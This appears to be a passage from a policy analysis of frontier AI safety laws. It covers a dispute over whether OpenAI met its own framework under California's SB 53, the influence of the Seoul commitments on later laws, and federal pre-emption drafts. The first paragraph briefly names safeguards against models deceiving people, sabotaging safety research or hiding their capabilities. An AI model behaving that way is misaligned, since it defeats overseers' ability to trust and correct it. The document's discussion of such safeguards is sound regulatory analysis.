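SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

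OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI had tried to clarify that it intended the extra safeguards to be necessary only when a high cybersecurity risk comes with an ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think the model had that ability.

The dispute exposes a weakness in any law that makes companies follow their own rules, because someone has to decide what the rules mean. A judge could read an unclear promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with standard contracts, or accept any reasonable reading, which would reward vague drafting. SB 53's good-faith exception would not settle this, since it covers what a company says about its framework, not whether the company follows it. If OpenAI's clarification changed what its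 framework required, the company had to publish a revised framework, not just a sentence in another document.

Only California's attorney general could bring this allegation to court. He sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026, but apparently over a different matter. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announces a case about cybersecurity incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Such a case could rest on SB 53, older consumer law or both. To win under SB 53, the state would need to show that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework, made a false statement about risk or failed to make a required report.

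### Did the international texts cause these laws?

The AI Act cannot have resulted from the Seoul commitments, although it and the other laws closely resemble them. EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and the member states gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the commitments appeared. The Hiroshima code is slightly older and may have had some influence. A recital to the Act refers to risks that "international approaches" have identified, including biological weapons and loss of control. Article 56 requires the AI Office to take such approaches into account when it helps to draw up codes, but neither passage names a particular text.

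California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, dates from February 2024, also before the Seoul commitments. The governor vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice, which they gave in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar et al., 2025). The Assembly committee that examined SB 53 named SB 1047, the AI Act and the experts' report as inspirations for the bill, but not the Seoul commitments.

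The legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. In a letter supporting the bill, Anthropic likewise said it would "formalize practices" that the company and other developers already followed. METR records that those practices began eight months before the Seoul summit.

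The other two states followed California. New York's governor said her state's law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine say the Illinois law uses the same template (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Company practice explains the American laws better than the Seoul commitments do, but the two causes are hard to separate. Seoul probably contributed indirectly, because companies published six frameworks in the month of its deadline. Without those frameworks, California's legislators would have had less reason to call frameworks an industry practice seven months later.

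CSIS prefers the term "coevolution". The same few companies, academics and campaign groups worked on most of these texts between 2023 and 2025. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a lead writer of the California report and a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU code. If CSIS is right, the order in which the texts appeared does not explain how the ideas spread.

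The evidence that the Seoul summit directly influenced legislation is weak even in South Korea, which co-hosted the summit and passed its AI Basic Act seven months later. A parliamentary subcommittee had already approved an earlier AI bill in February 2023, and the Act does not require companies to publish a safety framework, the most distinctive promise they made in Seoul.

The history also helps explain why the American laws are mild. California's bill lost its audit requirement and nine-tenths of its maximum penalty before it became law, and New York's lost its ban on releasing dangerous models. The remaining provisions largely require what the leading companies were already doing.

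### Attempts in Washington to override state laws

A federal statute could override state laws such as SB 53, which itself provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California could keep enforcing SB 53 unless a court stopped it.

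Two later proposals would combine pre-emption with federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one, a draft that House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

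The second proposal comes from Senate negotiators, who want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Reuters story. Their draft would also override state AI laws. In exchange, the federal government could stop a model's release, a power the states considered and gave up.

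If the House draft became law as written, state attorneys general would probably be unable to enforce SB 53 and its counterparts for three years. They would have a good argument that their ordinary consumer protection laws still applied, because a ban on deceiving customers does not target the development of AI models. A developer that skipped a promised test would then face much the same legal risk as before SB 53, plus any federal enforcement.
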